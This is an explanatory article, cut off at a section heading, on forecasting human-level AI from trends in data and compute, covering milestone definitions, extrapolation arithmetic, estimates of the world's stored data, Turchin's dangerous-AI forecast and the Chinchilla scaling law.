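# Forecasting human-level and superhuman AI from trends in data and computing power

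## The parts of a trend-based forecast

Trend-based forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) date a future milestone by measuring something that grows at a steady rate and projecting when it will reach a chosen level. The milestone is usually a machine that matches people at most mental work, or one that far surpasses them. Forecasters have used trends in computer speed, the volume of stored data, the computation used to train AI systems, the revenue of AI companies and AI systems' test scores. This kind of forecasting predates computers. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that in 1904 the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction as evidence of a general law of acceleration. He later applied the law to thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

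Some support for forecasting from trends comes from outside AI. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, cites a retrospective by Mullins (2012) on old technology forecasts, which suggests that quantitative trend analyses are typically more accurate than expert judgment. The method is harder to apply to AI because there is no direct measure of intelligence, so a forecaster has to extrapolate something measurable and then argue that it bears on the milestone being forecast.

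### Milestones

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. In his 1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains.

These phrases convey the idea but are too vague to forecast a date for. Vincent Müller and Bostrom faced this problem when they polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (online edition 2025), they explain that the notion of human-level intelligence is elusive and provokes resistance, and that established terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups. So they coined "high-level machine intelligence", meaning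 a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most" refers to most professions or to the professions in which most people work.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept the name but made the definition stricter, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although the two descriptions look nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. If it comes from the wording,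 then asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" shifted the forecast by 69 years, and a date quoted without its definition is nearly useless.

Other forecasters avoid the comparison with people in general. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined as AI with an impact on the world at least as big as that of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely avoids the term AGI because people define it so differently. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. An AI qualifies if the company would progress as fast with the AI and no human programmers as it would with human programmers and no AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, plans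 for "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

A narrow milestone is easier to check and to connect to a measurement, but its date is not a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. An automated coder might be poor at law or medicine, and the AI Futures Project treats it as the first of several stages on the way to superintelligence.

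### Inputs and outputs

Forecasters extend trends in two kinds of quantities. The first is inputs, which are what developers put into an AI system, chiefly data and computing power. Stored data is measured in zettabytes (one zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). The text that a language model learns from is measured in tokens, the units the model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. Computing power, or compute, is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a computation in total FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it.

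Algorithmic progress reduces the compute that a developer needs to reach a given performance. Forecasters account for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain since a reference year, and they call the product effective compute. If better methods have halved the compute needed since 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP relative to 2020.

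Outputs are what the finished system can do. The most quoted measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Revenue is a cruder measure.

Inputs can be measured in physical units, but a forecaster has to convert them into estimates of ability. Part of that conversion comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute. This is usually error at predicting the next token, which is still far from a measure of the ability to run a laboratory or a company. Output trends are closer to the milestone being forecast, but they depend on the test used. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time-horizon measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, warn that realistic work rarely has automatic scoring and often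 involves other agents, scarce resources and a changing environment. Growth in compute, staff and data also helped produce the past rise in test performance, so a slowdown in any of them could slow the output trend too.

### From growth to a date

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as money does at compound interest. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double at its current rate, stays constant. On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to see whether the growth rate has changed. On a logarithmic plot, each equal step up the vertical axis represents multiplication by the same number, such as ten, so exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. To make a trend forecast, the forecaster draws a horizontal line at the threshold,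 the level at which they think the milestone arrives, then extends the sloping line and reads off the year in which the two cross.

The algebra is short. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, then after t years it stands at its current level times g^t. Setting this equal to the threshold and taking logarithms gives:

years to go = ln(threshold / current level) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If a threshold is 1,000 times above the current level, growth of 58% a year (g = 1.58) reaches it in ln 1,000 / ln 1.58 = 6.91 / 0.457, or about 15 years. Fourfold yearly growth reaches it in 6.91 / 1.386, or about 5 years. If the threshold is actually ten times higher than the forecaster assumed, the numerator rises by ln 10, or 2.3, which delays the date by about 5 years in the first case and 1.7 years in the second.

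| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Years to a 1,000-fold rise | Delay if the threshold is ten times higher | Years at 20% growth that make up for one lost year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 18 months | 15.1 | 5.0 years | 2.5 |
| Fourfold | 6 months | 5.0 | 1.7 years | 7.6 |

Fast growth therefore makes the date less sensitive to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, relies on this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon was then doubling around every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and METR notes that a tenfold error in the absolute measurements would change the arrival date of a given capability by only around two years. The formula gives 1.9 years. METR is also more confident in the slope than in any single model's score, since a set of tasks that happens to be easy or hard for AI shifts all the scores together.

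An error in the threshold changes a forecast built on fast growth very little, but the forecast depends heavily on the growth lasting, as the last column of the table shows. If growth falls to 20% a year, making up for one lost year of 58% growth takes two and a half years, and making up for one lost year of fourfold growth takes more than seven.

The AI Futures Project's revenue forecast is a real example with all the numbers given. The Project estimated that frontier AI companies had a yearly revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, growing about 4.1 times a year, and asked when it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the scale of the world economy. That is a 5,000-fold rise, which takes ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.0 years, so revenue reaches the threshold at the end of 2031, as the Project says. Halving the threshold to $50 trillion makes the date six months earlier. If the threshold stays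 at $100 trillion but revenue only doubles every year, reaching it takes 12.3 years, until 2038.

### Four assumptions

Disputes about AI timelines (forecasts of when a stated milestone will arrive) concern four assumptions that anyone using the formula makes. They are almost never about the arithmetic, which is simple.

One assumption of a trend-based forecast is that the measured quantity tracks what is being forecast. Adams had a real doubling rate for coal, but no good reason to think that thought kept pace with mining. Revenue is a better measure because customers pay for what AI can do, but it also reflects prices, fashion and competition. The AI Futures Project gives revenue some weight but bases its own model on measured capability.

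A forecaster must also know the threshold, the level at which human-level AI appears. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil took theirs from estimates of the brain's computing speed, and Cotra from estimates of the compute it would take to train something like a brain. Kwa and colleagues chose a time horizon of 167 working hours, or one month of work, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. These are all reasoned choices, but nobody has observed the threshold itself. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the problem with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Perplexity falls along a predictable line, but nobody could have said in advance how low it would have to be for a model to play chess at a given standard.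 This is a strong objection to precise dates. It is weaker against approximate dates when growth is fast, because at fourfold annual growth even a hundredfold error in the threshold shifts the date by only 3.3 years.

A forecast also needs a reason to think that crossing the threshold will produce the capability. A laboratory could own a computer as powerful as a brain and not know how to program it. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom treated hardware and software separately. He calculated that, with a doubling time of two years, the best supercomputer would reach the upper estimate of the brain's processing power before 2019. He reasonably added that the exact numbers did not matter much, since he claimed only that such hardware would almost certainly exist well before 2050. He granted that the time needed to solve the software problem is harder to analyse rigorously. The science-fiction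 writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge based his predictions of 1993 on hardware trends. Ten years later, as Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) recounts in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), Vinge noted that sufficient hardware might arrive before the software problem was solved. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, the philosopher David Chalmers doubted hardware extrapolation in 2010 because the algorithms looked hard.

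Developers have since found methods that turn more compute into more ability, which makes the assumption easier to accept. Shah and colleagues even base a safety plan on "approximate continuity", the expectation that general capability will not leap while inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually. But continuity does not determine how much ability a given increase in compute brings. Thomas Kwa estimates this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), where the share of AI research tasks that AI can do depends on the logarithm of effective compute. His range for the strength of that link implies that AI needs between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute to go from half of the tasks to 73% of them. He describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses". For 2026, he assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold and efficiency fivefold,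 so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that rate, the low figure takes seven months and the high one twenty, so rapid growth again makes a large uncertainty about the compute needed into a modest one about the date.

The remaining assumption is that the growth continues. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom listed this as one of two conditions for a technological transformation of humanity, along with the feasibility of superintelligence, and held that neither could be guaranteed in advance. The AI Futures Project expects the inputs to AI progress to slow at some point as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted already. The rule favours fast trends, because they need less time to produce a given increase. A six-year-old trend of fourfold annual growth has to last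 only five more years to rise 1,000-fold, while a trend of 58% annual growth has to last fifteen. But steep growth also uses up money and materials quickly. Kwa's model has compute growth slowing from 2.6-fold a year until 2029 to 1.25-fold by 2058. A 1,000-fold rise would take seven years at the first rate and 31 at the second.

An error in the threshold or the growth rate shifts the date by an amount a forecaster can calculate. Correcting the numbers cannot fix a forecast that tracks the wrong quantity or is wrong about what crossing the threshold produces. At best, such a forecast gives the year in which one ingredient of human-level AI becomes available.

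### Median and earliest dates

The formula gives a single year when each input is a single number. To account for uncertainty, forecasters enter ranges and get a range of years. In the worked example, a threshold of 100 to 10,000 times the current level and growth of between 58% and fourfold a year give waits of 3.3 to 20 years. If forecasters also assign probabilities to the values in each range, they get a probability distribution over dates. People usually quote its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached.

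Such distributions tend to be lopsided, with a longer tail towards later dates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The formula partly explains this shape, because faster growth can bring the date no closer than the present, while slowing growth can delay it almost indefinitely.

Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, argues that the median is the wrong figure for anyone concerned with risk. An engineer needs to know the earliest time a bridge might collapse, rather than the average time. Someone who prepares for dangerous AI by the median date has a 50% chance of being too late. Turchin proposes planning for the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 5%, and he places the 10% date before 2030. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the estimated probability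 that machines would outperform people at every task reached 10% in 2027 but did not reach 50% until 2047.

This is hard to fault as advice about preparation, but an early date is difficult to test as a forecast. Turchin conceded in 2021 that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed. But if a forecaster gives an event only a 5% chance of happening by some year, its failure to happen by then is little evidence against the forecast. The early end of a distribution also depends most on the forecaster's judgment about unlikely combinations, such as a low threshold together with unusually fast growth, and past data provide little evidence of how likely those are.

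## The growth of the world's data and the argument drawn from it

Data is one of the main inputs to AI, and the amount in the world has grown exponentially for decades. Some authors have taken that growth as a sign that machines are overtaking the human mind. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what they count, since estimates of the world's data for about the same year differ by a factor of up to 300.

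### Counting the world's data

In *How Much Information?* (2000), Lyman and Varian's team at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to estimate how much new information the world produces each year on paper, film, disks and tape, and over the telephone, the airwaves and the internet. The project's website, UC Berkeley's *how much info* (2000), put the total at the equivalent of 250 megabytes for every person on earth. On the site, the team thanked EMC, a maker of storage equipment, for financial support, and used question marks in the text to show where it had to make "questionable" assumptions.

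*How Much Information? 2003* (2003), from Berkeley's School of Information Management and Systems (SIMS), repeated the team's earlier exercise and estimated that people stored about 5 exabytes of new information in 2002. An exabyte is 10^18 bytes, a thousandth of a zettabyte. Magnetic media, mostly hard disks, held 92% of the stored information. Another 18 exabytes of new information passed through telephones, radio, television and the internet, and 98% of that was telephone calls.

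The team estimated that newly stored information grew by about 30% a year, but this rate is uncertain. The total in its summary table rose by 69%, which is 30% a year if the rise took two years but only 19% a year over the three years from 1999 to 2002. Nearly three fifths of the rise came from digital video tape, flash memory and audio minidiscs, which the earlier study had left out. Some of that may be real growth rather than wider coverage, but the figures don't show how much.

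Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, measured how much information the world's devices could store, send and process. They tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including books, vinyl records, hard disks and mobile phones. For each one, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance of a single device and converted the results into "optimally compressed" bytes. Compression removes the predictable parts of a file so that it takes up less space, and the conversion puts videotapes from 1986 and hard disks from 2007 on the same scale.

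Hilbert and López estimated that in 2007 the world could store 2.9 × 10^20 bytes, or 290 exabytes, and its general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second. Storage had grown by 23% a year since 1986, two-way telecommunication by 28% and general-purpose computing by 58%. The writer Kevin Kelly converted these rates into doubling times on his blog, The Technium: 40 months for storage, 34 for telecommunication and 18 for computing. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) revised the rates for storage and computing to 25% and 61%. At those rates, storage grew about 120-fold from 1986 to 2007 and computing about 22,000-fold, so computing gives a much steeper trend in the power of machines than storage does.

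Hilbert and López's storage figure measures capacity, because they had no statistics on how full the world's disks were. An empty disk therefore counts as much as a full one. They also counted copies. In 2000, CDs, DVDs and other optical discs made up 10.5% of their storage total but only 0.002% of the Berkeley team's, because people mostly use discs for backups and for distributing films, music and software. The difference is even larger for television. The Berkeley team estimated that the world's stations produced 69 petabytes of original programming in 2002 (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte). Hilbert and López estimated that the world's television sets displayed 1,113,000 petabytes in 2000, 16,000 times as much.

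International Data Corporation (IDC), a market-research company, published estimates of the "digital universe" with EMC between 2007 and 2014. According to Hilbert and López, IDC tracked 33 technologies and, like their own study, did not separate originals from duplicates. Its totals therefore do not measure how much new material there is to learn from.

| What the estimate covers | Exabytes | Year | Source |
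|---|---|---|---|
| New information in storage | about 5 | 2002 | SIMS |
| The same, after compression | about 3.4 | 2002 | SIMS |
| New information in telephone calls, broadcasts and internet traffic | about 18 | 2002 | SIMS |
| All two-way telecommunication, compressed | 65 | 2007 | Hilbert and López |
| All broadcasts that people received, compressed | 1,900 | 2007 | Hilbert and López |
| Capacity of all storage devices, for compressed data | 290 | 2007 | Hilbert and López |

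Hilbert and López think such counts differ because they measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. That is fair, but it means figures from different rows don't belong on one growth curve. It also means a forecaster who uses one of these totals has to explain why that total, and not another, should track intelligence.

### The comparison with DNA and the brain

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, based an argument about evolution on the storage figures. Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp are biologists, and Hilbert co-wrote the inventory. They describe the history of life as a series of transitions, each bringing a new way to store and copy information. DNA took over from RNA, single cells joined into larger organisms, and animals began to pass on learned behaviour and then language. They argue that digital information is the latest step, because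 computers copy it almost without error, some of it spreads more than the rest, and AI acts on it much as a body expresses its genes.

They use four comparisons to show that digital information has reached a biological scale:

1. **The DNA of all humans.** They put the world's digital storage in 2014 at about 5 zettabytes, or 5 × 10^21 bytes. There were 7.2 billion people, each with a genome of 6.2 billion nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and one byte can encode four of them. Everyone's genomes together would therefore fill about 10^19 bytes, a five-hundredth of digital storage.
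2. **The DNA of all living things.** They take this to be 1.325 × 10^37 bytes, and calculate that digital storage will rival it in about 110 years.
3. **The speed of one brain.** They cite estimates of between 10^15 and 10^17 synaptic operations a second. The world's general-purpose computers were already carrying out more than 10^18 instructions a second in 2007.
4. **The memory of one brain.** They put this at about 10^12 bytes, a terabyte. Dividing the 5 zettabytes among 7.2 billion people gives 0.7 terabytes each, which they count as a match.

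They conclude that information technology "has vastly exceeded the cognitive capacity of any single human being", and that it did so a decade earlier than predicted. They measure capacity by the number of operations a system can perform and the amount of information it can store.

Gillings and colleagues use different denominators when they compare technology with the brain. For speed, they compare all the world's computers with one brain, but for memory, they divide the world's storage by its population. If they had divided computing power in the same way, each person's share in 2007 would have been about 10^9 instructions a second, which is between a million and a hundred million times below their range for the brain. If they had compared the world's entire storage with one brain, it would have exceeded the brain's memory long before 2014. On the revised figures of Hilbert and López, the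 world could store 2.6 exabytes in 1986, mostly on paper, film and tape, which is 2.6 million times one brain's memory. The date at which technology overtakes a person can therefore fall before 1986 or well after 2007, depending on which ratio is used. Separately, it is uncertain how many operations a second the brain performs.

The comparison with human DNA has a similar problem. Gillings and colleagues count each person's genome once. Hilbert and López had earlier counted the DNA in all 60 trillion cells of a single adult, which comes to more than 10^22 bytes, and concluded that one person's DNA can store more than all our devices combined. Both calculations are correct, but Gillings and colleagues count the DNA in every cell for the biosphere, so their figures for humans and for all life are based on different counting methods.

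### When storage would match the biosphere

The figure for all life comes from Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*. They combined estimates of the mass or number of plants, animals, microbes and viruses with typical cell masses and genome sizes to get (5.3 ± 3.6) × 10^37 base pairs. At four base pairs per byte, 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs is the 1.325 × 10^37 bytes that Gillings and colleagues use.

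The formula from the previous section gives the date. Storage has to grow by a factor of (1.325 × 10^37) / (5 × 10^21), or 2.65 × 10^15, whose natural logarithm is 35.5. Gillings and colleagues say storage grows by "some 30–38%" a year, but only the top of that range produces their figure of 110 years.

| Yearly growth | Origin of the rate | Years from 2014 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Top of the range in Gillings and colleagues | 110 | 2124 |
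| 32% | Doubling every 2.5 years, also in Gillings and colleagues | 128 | 2142 |
| 30% | Bottom of their range | 135 | 2149 |
| 25% | Revised rate in Hilbert and López | 159 | 2173 |
| 23% | Original rate in Hilbert and López | 172 | 2186 |

It is not clear which rate is right. Gillings and colleagues cite the 2011 inventory for their growth rate, although its headline rate for storage is 23%, possibly because they count only digital storage, which grew faster than the total while it was replacing paper, film and tape. That replacement was 94% complete by 2007 and cannot happen again, which is a reason to prefer the lower rates for a forecast of more than a century. But their starting point supports a higher rate, because going from 290 exabytes in 2007 to 5 zettabytes in 2014 takes growth of 50% a year. That is faster than any rate they mention, and they do not show how they extrapolated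 the figure. If they counted differently in 2014, the two figures should not be plotted on the same growth curve.

The size of the threshold affects the date much less. At 38% growth, the error range of Landenmark and colleagues moves the date by less than four years. They also count every base pair as unique information, so a billion identical bacteria count a billion times. They argue that even clones interact separately with their surroundings, but this method greatly overcounts how much distinct information life contains. Even if the true threshold were a million times lower, storage growing at 38% would reach it only 43 years sooner, in about 2081.

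The weakest part of the forecast is the assumption that the growth continues for so long. Hilbert gave the reasoning behind such extrapolations in a 2011 statement from the University of Southern California, where he called the totals "minuscule" beside the information that nature handles but pointed out that nature's total stays fairly constant while technology's grows exponentially. Any exponential will overtake any constant if it continues long enough. The inventory began in 1986, so the trend was 28 years old in 2014. By the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, it would last about as long again, until about 2042. Even at 38% a year, storage would by then have grown about 8,000-fold, far short of the 2.65 × 10^15-fold rise the forecast requires. Gillings and colleagues accept that continued expansion will need more energy or a major innovation, since data centres had raised their share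 of the world's electricity use from 1% to almost 3% in a decade.

None of these dates is a forecast of when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive. Gillings and colleagues do not give such a forecast, and their figure of 110 years is not one. They expect biological and digital information to merge, think this transition has already begun, and say it could end in either cooperation or conflict.

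### Turchin's forecast and the "human dataset"

Alexey Turchin comes closer to using data to predict when AI will arrive. The first version of his paper, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* (2019), placed the earliest dangerous AI in the next 10 to 20 years. Reviewers had advised him to remove more precise dates, in case they encouraged states to pursue AI. He restored them in the 2021 revision and gave dangerous AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2030.

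Turchin uses "dangerous AI" to mean AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, which it might do by acting independently in the world, improving itself or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. This is a lower threshold than human-level AI, because a system that could design a pandemic virus would meet it even if it could not do most jobs.

The abstract of the revision lists five lines of evidence, and they differ a good deal in quality:

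- **Hardware.** Turchin takes 10^16 FLOP per second, near the low end of published estimates for the brain, as the level at which human-level performance becomes possible. The supercomputer Summit was already 20 times faster. He infers that the main limit is now algorithms, but then the hardware trend can no longer say much about the date.
- **Neural networks.** Their test scores and sizes were rising fast, and he extrapolates to roughly human-level performance around 2025. One of his projections has networks reaching 100 trillion adjustable parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses, in 2024. Another, from the growth of image-recognition networks, has them doing so in the middle of the 2030s.
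- **Surveys.** He reads about a 15% chance of human-level AI by 2030 from a 2016 survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues.
- **Models of accelerating history.** Several authors have fitted curves to past revolutions or population growth that shoot up to infinity at a fixed date, and he finds that these dates cluster around 2030.
- **Our place in the history of AI research.** If we are observing this research at a random moment, and it had lasted 67 years by 2018, there is an even chance that it will end in success within another 67, by 2085. Turchin then divides the 67 years by ten because the number of researchers has grown tenfold, which gives about 2025. He calls this "just a speculation".

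Turchin treats the agreement between these methods as support for the date, but they are not independent enough for that, and he grants that surveys reflect the same technological trends. Apart from the surveys, only the argument from our place in the history of AI research gives a probability, which is an even chance by 2085 before he adjusts it. The other three methods give a year in which some quantity becomes large enough or some curve breaks down, and he gets "before 2030" by adding a few years of uncertainty to "around 2025". His 10% is therefore mostly a judgment and does not follow from the trends.

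Both versions of the paper have a section on the growth of datasets, although it is not among the five. The section begins with ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled images used in one of the first successes of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Turchin then describes an experiment in which Sun and colleagues increased the number of training images by factors of 10 and 100, up to 375 million, and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images. Extrapolating from their results, he estimates that performance would become nearly perfect at 100 billion images, or about a million hours of video.

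He compares this with what he calls the human dataset, everything a child experiences in 12 years. He puts it at about 100,000 hours of video, or 10 billion images at 30 frames a second. In the 2019 version, he says that datasets had grown 300-fold in five years, doubling about every eight months. Growing from 375 million images to 10 billion takes about five doublings, or three to four years, so he expected datasets of human size in 2021 or 2022.

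The arithmetic is correct, except that 12 years comes to 100,000 hours only if the hours a child spends asleep are included. But he describes the two thresholds as surprisingly similar when they differ by a factor of ten, and at his own growth rate the larger one takes about two more years to reach. He also does not show that a network would learn as much from 10 billion frames as a child does, and in the section heading he claims only that such a dataset "may be able to provide human-level performance". A table in the 2019 version lists a date for most of its methods, but the row for the size of the training dataset is blank. The revision, which he finished in late 2021, still gives 2021 or 2022, and both years passed without human-level AI.

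Turchin plans for the earliest plausible date, when the cumulative probability reaches 5%, instead of the median. He supports this threshold by comparing AI with full-scale nuclear war, which he says has a chance of around 1% a year, and argues that AI deserves a similar effort at prevention. Applied to the survey by Grace and colleagues, the 5% threshold gave 2022. This caution causes trouble when he builds it into the estimates themselves, as when he chooses a low figure for the brain's speed on the grounds that planning around the median would be unsafe. If dangerous AI needs both enough hardware and the right algorithms, and each independently has a 10% chance of being ready by some early date, the chance that both are ready is only 1%. A forecaster who takes the optimistic end of every input therefore gets a date much less likely than 10%, and cannot tell how much less.

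### From stored bytes to intelligence

The world's storage and computing power have both passed the levels used in the argument from data, and neither crossing produced a machine with anything like general intelligence. In 1986, the world's storage was more than a million times one brain's memory. Hilbert and López calculated that in 1999 the world's computers matched the maximum number of nerve impulses in one brain. A defender could reasonably reply that these capacities are necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. In that case, each crossing marks only a date before which intelligent machines were impossible, and for storage that date was too long ago to tell us anything about the future.

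Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to know. SIMS warned that its method measures only the volume of information, not its quality or usefulness. If everyone backed up their photographs twice, the world's stored data would rise sharply without adding any knowledge. Compression does not solve the problem. It shortens each file, but Hilbert and López still counted every copy. A file of random digits cannot be compressed, so it counts in full even though it contains nothing to learn.

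In biology, the quantity of information does not track intelligence. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that plants hold about two thirds of the world's DNA, that bacteria and other simple microbes hold most of the rest, and that animals, including humans, hold less than 1%. By Gillings and colleagues' figures, the largest known plant genome is about 40 times the size of the human genome. There is therefore no reason to expect that stored digital data will amount to a mind once there is as much of it as there is DNA.

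The popular claim that human knowledge doubles every 12 hours also confuses data with knowledge, and the growth rate is impossible. If the 5 zettabytes of 2014 had doubled every 12 hours, they would have passed 10^90 bytes within four months, a number Gillings and colleagues cite as the information content of the observable universe. Knowledge is harder to measure than storage, but no record of it could have grown that fast for even half a year.

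The argument lacks a mechanism that turns stored data into ability. Gillings and colleagues come closest to offering one when they say that AI expresses digital information as an organism expresses genes. But a cell already contains the machinery that reads its DNA, whereas somebody has to write a program that can learn from the files on a disk. The growth of storage is no guide to when that will happen.

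Turchin's section on datasets is better in this respect because it concerns data that a learning program uses and starts from a measured relationship between data and performance. That relationship also weakens the case for a sudden arrival. If performance rises with the logarithm of the data, every tenfold increase brings the same improvement. With data doubling every eight months, a tenfold increase takes a little over two years, so exponential growth in data produces only steady gains in performance. In addition, Sun and colleagues measured image recognition, and a system could become nearly perfect at that and still be unable to plan or reason.

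The remaining part of the argument is that abundant digital data made modern machine learning possible. Turchin attributes the breakthrough of 2012 to training on very large datasets such as ImageNet and to networks with many layers, which cheap graphics processors had made affordable. Programs could learn from such data only once it was digital, and in the mid-1980s less than 1% of the world's stored information was. Gillings and colleagues also note that training a system on examples can be more efficient than programming it by hand, which is why a large supply of examples is valuable.

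But the data that matters for training AI is a tiny part of the total. If each of the 375 million images in the experiment by Sun and colleagues took up 100 kilobytes, SIMS's figure for a low-resolution photograph, they would total about 38 terabytes. In 2007, the world's devices could have stored nearly eight million such collections. Developers needed data of the right kind, methods that could learn from it and enough computing power to run them, rather than a larger world total. A forecast that uses data therefore has to measure the part that can train an AI system.

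## How much of the data can train an AI system

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make that token slightly more likely. The text itself contains the correct answers, so developers can train on ordinary web pages without paying people to label them.

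Researchers measure progress by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how the loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Their models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

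L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. It is above zero because a sentence can usually continue in several ways, and no model could always guess the right one. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, since the model takes a finite number of learning steps on a sample of all possible text.

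The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. Their constants matched the data much better than the original ones, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as they later confirmed. The early stop also produced margins of error so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

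| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The last column comes from asking how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so total compute C is roughly 6ND, and a bigger model has to learn from less text. The loss is lowest where a 1% increase in N would help as much as a 1% increase in D, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for D gives:

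best D ∝ C^(α/(α + β))

With the corrected constants, this exponent is 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. All are close to a half, so the best dataset size grows roughly as the square root of compute. A developer with four times the compute should about double the size of both the model and the dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the nearly constant ratio of tokens to parameters to α and β being nearly equal. With the corrected values, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the best ratio by only about 16%.

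Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The rule also made text look scarcer. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers with ten times as much compute use only 1.8 times as much text, whereas under the square-root rule they need 3.2 times as much.

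### What another doubling of data buys

Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^−β, which is a 22% cut with the corrected constants. Because the term shrinks with each doubling, the same percentage cut reduces it by a smaller amount each time.

| Training tokens | Data term, original constants | Data term, corrected constants | Saved by the next doubling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.017 |
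| 15 trillion | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| 300 trillion | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The lower rows of the table extrapolate far beyond the 500 billion tokens of the largest original runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and found that its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The general pattern of diminishing returns is therefore much more reliable than the third decimal place of the table's figures.

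The practical value of these small reductions in loss is harder to judge, because the corrected formula predicts only a model's error in guessing text, not its general ability. It puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97 and that of an infinitely large model with infinite data at 1.82. This difference would raise the typical probability given to the correct next token from 14% to 16%. Lower loss tends to accompany better test results, and Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

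### The stock of human text

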